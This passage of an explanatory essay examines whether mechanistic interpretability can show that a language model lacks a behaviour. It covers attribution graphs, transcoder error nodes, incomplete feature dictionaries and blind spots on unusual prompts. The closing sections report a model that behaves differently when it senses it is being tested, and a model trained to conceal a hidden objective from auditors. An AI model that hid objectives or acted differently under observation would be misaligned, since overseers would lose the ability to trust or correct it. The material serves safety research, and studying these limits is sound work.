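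The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which such mistakes would be common. A circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The first $n$ bits no longer affect whether the property holds, so there are effectively $2^n$ inputs to consider, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of breaking it. The property then holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ has to accept every circuit for which the property holds, and if the unchanged bits are the only visible structure, it will presumably accept the others too. About 63% of the accepted circuits in this group would then have a bad input. So even if the conjecture is true, $V$ might not be reliable enough to support a claim that some behaviour never occurs.

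The conjecture dates from 2023 and still seems to be open. The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture would imply much stronger ones.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a property that held for every input would be surprising. They found that very wide, deep networks have nearly independent outputs only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

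An ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its output is never negative. Two unrelated inputs produce values with the same positive average, so their correlation is about 0.32 after one layer and approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, from the ReLU's output fixes this. In the proposed version, the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

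Dunbar and Aaronson think the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure. If it is false, they think networks that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. But their theorem is about networks with random weights, and training might make explanations easier or harder to find.

The Alignment Research Center, which is behind the conjecture, has meanwhile turned to estimation. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a new focus on predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 personal account by one of the center's researchers, reports good progress on networks with random weights, but says that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using the structure that training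 adds.

The same account describes a further difficulty. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a researcher could see every path and still learn no more than testing would show. The proposed workaround is to record each piece of structure as it forms during training, before anything can hide it.

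## Feature-level path sums in large language models

Worst-case proofs do not yet scale to full-size language models. To study these models, researchers trace paths on one prompt at a time, between features rather than whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

### Replacing the MLP layers

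Besides being nonlinear, MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues replace them with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activities $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

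$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so few features are active on any one token.

The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, a dictionary of 10 million features has an error of 11.5%. When this dictionary replaced all the smaller model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but the predictions still changed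 too often for the replacement to substitute for the model.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a constant for each layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, it matches the original only on that prompt, because the added constants are specific to it.

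### Path sums within and between features

The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each likely next token and each of the added constants, which are called error nodes. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} (d_s^\ell)^\top \Big(\sum_{p \in P_\ell} \pi_p\Big)\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. $P_\ell$ contains every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and bypasses, and $\pi_p$ is the product of the frozen attention weights and OV matrices along route $p$. Even a single edge is therefore a path sum, and a backward pass through the frozen model computes it without listing the routes.

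One of the prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. So even in this simple example, near-zero influence in the graph may not mean that the word has no effect.

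To measure how much each node matters through all paths together, they replace every edge by its absolute value and divide by the total of the edges entering the same node. Each node's incoming edges then sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

This is the series from Wright's path analysis, but without the signs.

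Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature F, −2 from feature G and 1 from an error node. By absolute value, their shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. F receives 4 from a token and 1 from an error node, while G receives 1 from each. The token's influence on the logit is then $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac45 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 \approx 0.57$, and the remaining 0.43 comes from error nodes. This 0.57 is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that travels from the tokens through features to the output.

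The completeness score is a more lenient measure. It is calculated by finding the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averaging these shares with more weight on nodes that have more influence. In the example it is 0.76, which is higher because a path that starts at an error node and then passes through a feature gets partial credit.

Removing the signs from edges helps with claims of absence, because edges of 3 and −3 into the same node no longer cancel. But each edge is itself a signed sum over routes, and those routes can still cancel. If one attention head contributes 2 from $s$ to $t$ and another contributes −2, the edge is zero and the graph shows no connection.

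### Pruning the graph

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The usual procedure ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of it, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance completeness against readability. For a second acronym prompt, they give these figures, in which pruned nodes count as errors:

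| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Longer texts need coarser units, so *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives each feature one node per turn of a conversation instead of one per token. It applies this to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refuses a request, then complies, and finally produces degenerate text. Pruning still left about 1,300 of the 7,239 nodes and 110,000 of the 10.4 million edges, and the researchers then picked out a chain of features by hand.

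A node's influence also depends on the probabilities of the tokens it affects. If a feature promotes only a token with a probability of one in a million, its influence is at most one millionth, so pruning will almost certainly remove it. A search for the causes of a forbidden token should therefore trace back from that token's own logit, however unlikely the token is.

### How much of the influence comes from errors

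Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". The replacement score means that about 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Such transcoders usually need longer paths, and each extra step can introduce more error.

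Newer dictionaries have not clearly solved this problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared graphs built from public transcoders with graphs built from the model's own most active neurons, on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another had lower ones. Using all the neurons gives a perfect score of 1, because nothing is left to reconstruct, but makes the graph far too large to read.

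According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing residual-stream error nodes from feature circuits severely disrupts the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that error nodes' share of the influence tends to be largest on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

An attacker would try unusual prompts. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graph would presumably have been just as uninformative about the cause if the model had complied.

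### Graphs that explain attention

Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph traces this answer to features on the "B" token but doesn't show why the model attended to that option.

Kamath and colleagues traced the attention scores to pairs of features and found that the relevant heads attend to an option partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. When they suppressed that feature on option B and added it to another option, the answer changed. They couldn't tell how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

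The method also has to determine which heads carry each edge. To avoid an exponential number of routes, Kamath and colleagues learn features of the residual stream at every layer, so an edge crosses only one attention layer, but the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear. They also tried learning features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. A high attention score explains only part of an attention pattern, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions. Explaining why a head didn't attend elsewhere still requires manual inspection.

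Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in which a team at Fudan University replaces both attention and MLP layers with learned features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains a model so that most attention connections are zero. Explaining 90% of an average edge in the retrained model takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The zeros make absence easier to establish, but only in the retrained model.

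### Features that are inactive on the prompt

At any one token, fewer than one in 100,000 of Haiku's 30 million dictionary features are active. The graph omits the inactive features, although some of them may affect the answer by being off. For example, Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model may invent a fact about someone because the "can't answer" features were suppressed, but the graph leaves those features out.

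Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher already has a pair of prompts that turn the feature on and off, but it helps less when the trigger is unknown. For example, a feature that responds only to a combination of three rare tokens would be inactive on both prompts of any pair that lacks that combination.

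The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could show every direct connection between features. In practice, many of the largest connections are between features that are never active together, and these are probably interference. Filtering out all connections between such features makes the rest easier to read, but it also deletes any connection through which one feature always prevents another from becoming active. Such connections may matter most for claims about refusal.

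The researchers got a fuller picture by restricting the domain to sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where they could run all 10,000 prompts and plot when each feature is active. To add 36 and 59, the model combines a path for the final digit with paths for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers had mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. There is no complete list of prompts for deception, so similar mistakes would be much harder to catch.

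### When the replacement works differently

A transcoder could perfectly reconstruct every MLP output on its training data and still compute a different function on other inputs. Similarly, a linear unit matches the ReLU neuron in the earlier network $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ only when $x$ is non-negative.

To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A more favourable test compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.

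The experiments that confirm particular mechanisms are less suited to showing absence. Researchers usually disturb a group of features together and report the range of layers with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero to change the output. This is a sensible test of whether a proposed mechanism exists, but it gives little evidence about whether the small effects elsewhere in the graph are negligible.

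Cross-layer features can also remove a connection from the graph by design. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders contains a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen one another. In the cross-layer version, one early feature writes to all the later layers, so the chain disappears. If the model does use that chain, the shorter graph leaves out part of the model's computation, even though the graph's output is exact.

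Shabalin and Piotrowski found a more general mismatch in the 13 transcoders they examined. In late layers, about half of all feature activity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. These features matched the MLP layer's response to small changes in its input, while the others improved the reconstruction but mostly did not match that response. Keeping only the strongest neurons and training a linear correction gave a worse reconstruction than the transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. A good reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that the model uses the features in the graph.

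### The proposal to list every feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed going beyond single prompts by listing all of a model's features, a hope that Olah later took up. They thought this would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. They saw superposition as the main obstacle, because a network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. With a complete list, researchers could unfold the network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature. Much of the list's appeal is that it would also cover dangers nobody had thought to test for.

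The list of features could support a universal claim only if it left no error on any input in the domain and the description of each feature were correct on all those inputs. Current dictionaries meet neither condition, and some critics doubt that a complete list exists.

The number of features depends on how finely we divide them. A model that represents ten colours and ten shapes separately needs 20 features, but a large enough dictionary can instead learn a feature for each of the 100 combinations. In the extreme case, it could have one feature for every training example, which would make the list complete but useless. Ameisen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger dictionaries had more specialised features. General features can also stop covering cases that have their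 own specific features. For example, a feature for US cities may exclude New York and Los Angeles.

The lists of features are also hard to reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. About 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when each had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when each had a million. Some of the unmatched features may describe real properties of the text, but a researcher who finds no deception feature in one transcoder can't assume that another would lack one too.

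The model's own neurons form a finite list that stays the same between runs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found their strongest activity about as easy to interpret as that of transcoder features. The results for weaker activity were more mixed. Individual neurons also did not isolate specific concepts well. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself about three quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The neurons could still be used to detect the phrases with high accuracy, so the information was present without a dedicated neuron.

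The unit on which features are defined also matters. In one test in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a model had answered an arithmetic question incorrectly. Features defined on single tokens captured the digits and the numerical reasoning, but only features defined on the whole turn captured the fact that the answer was wrong. Dishonesty is also a property of a whole answer, so a list of token-level features could easily omit it.

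### Harmful behaviour from harmless features

Even a complete list of a model's features might not show that the model lacks a behaviour. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) argues that no feature is dangerous in itself. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation probably draws on ordinary features such as the date, its location and what the user needs, and removing those features would make the model less useful. Segerie also argues that a system can deceive people even if no single part of it is deceptive, and that some of the reasoning may take place outside the model, for example if it follows instructions in a document.

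Two features that are harmless separately can produce a forbidden token together. Suppose the token's logit is 1.5 below the highest logit, and each feature raises it by 1 when active. Either feature alone leaves the token 0.5 behind, but both together put it 0.5 ahead. An inspector who checked the features one by one would approve both, and would find no third feature that detects the combination.

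More selective combinations do need their own features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if a feature adds up separate inputs from two numbers, and is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The inputs for the first two sums have the same total as the inputs for the other two, so if both of the first two are above the threshold, the other two can't both be below it. To respond only to sums of 5, the model needs intermediate features for particular pairs. A complete list of features would include these, but someone would still have to recognise what they do.

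Defenders can reply that Olah's version of the aim concerns circuits, not features with alarming names, so a model may represent deception as long as the feature takes no part in producing its answers. This answers the objection about the gun. But Segerie regards it as the same plan moved from features to circuits, and the example with two harmless features is still a problem, because the circuit in that example contains nothing suspicious. The claim also depends on which circuit explanation the researcher accepts, since several may fit.

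A more modest reply is that dictionaries can be useful without being complete. Ameisen and colleagues expect that dictionaries with several levels of generality could reduce the splitting problem, and that better methods will reveal more of the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to continue the research, but if the dictionary is incomplete, we cannot infer from the list that a behaviour is absent.

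### How much weight the researchers give this evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team makes limited claims for its graphs. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests, and state that they cannot guarantee that the replacement model works as the original does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more ambitiously of a kind of "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

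Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, argued in another 2025 essay that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI. He still values it as one safeguard among several, because it can sometimes catch problems that the others miss.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to understand without losing the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. They note that at Google DeepMind, feature dictionaries did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns directly. This may well be better for controlling a model, but a pattern found from examples of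 dishonesty can also miss kinds of dishonesty not included in the examples.

Developers have begun to use internal evidence when they assess a model before release. An early example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025. The model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may have been partly due to this awareness. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Behavioural tests alone might have suggested that the model lacked this misbehaviour. The internal evidence, used alongside them, weakened that conclusion.

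### Audits for a planted objective

The best way to find out how often such methods miss something is to test them on a model in which something has been deliberately hidden. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (the automatic graders used in training) would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

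The successful teams used feature dictionaries, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't measure interpretability alone. Three successes are also too few to establish a low miss rate, because the 95% upper bound is 63% by the same calculation as for clean tests.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise many times with an AI agent as the investigator. The agent found the objective in about 13% of investigations, and in about 42% of cases when a second agent combined the findings of many investigations.

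Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective of this type, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result from the single agent lowers that chance to 8.8%, and a clean result from the combined investigations lowers it to 6.1%. These figures assume that the audit would detect a real objective as often as it detects the planted one, but nobody has measured the detection rate for objectives that arise unintentionally in training.
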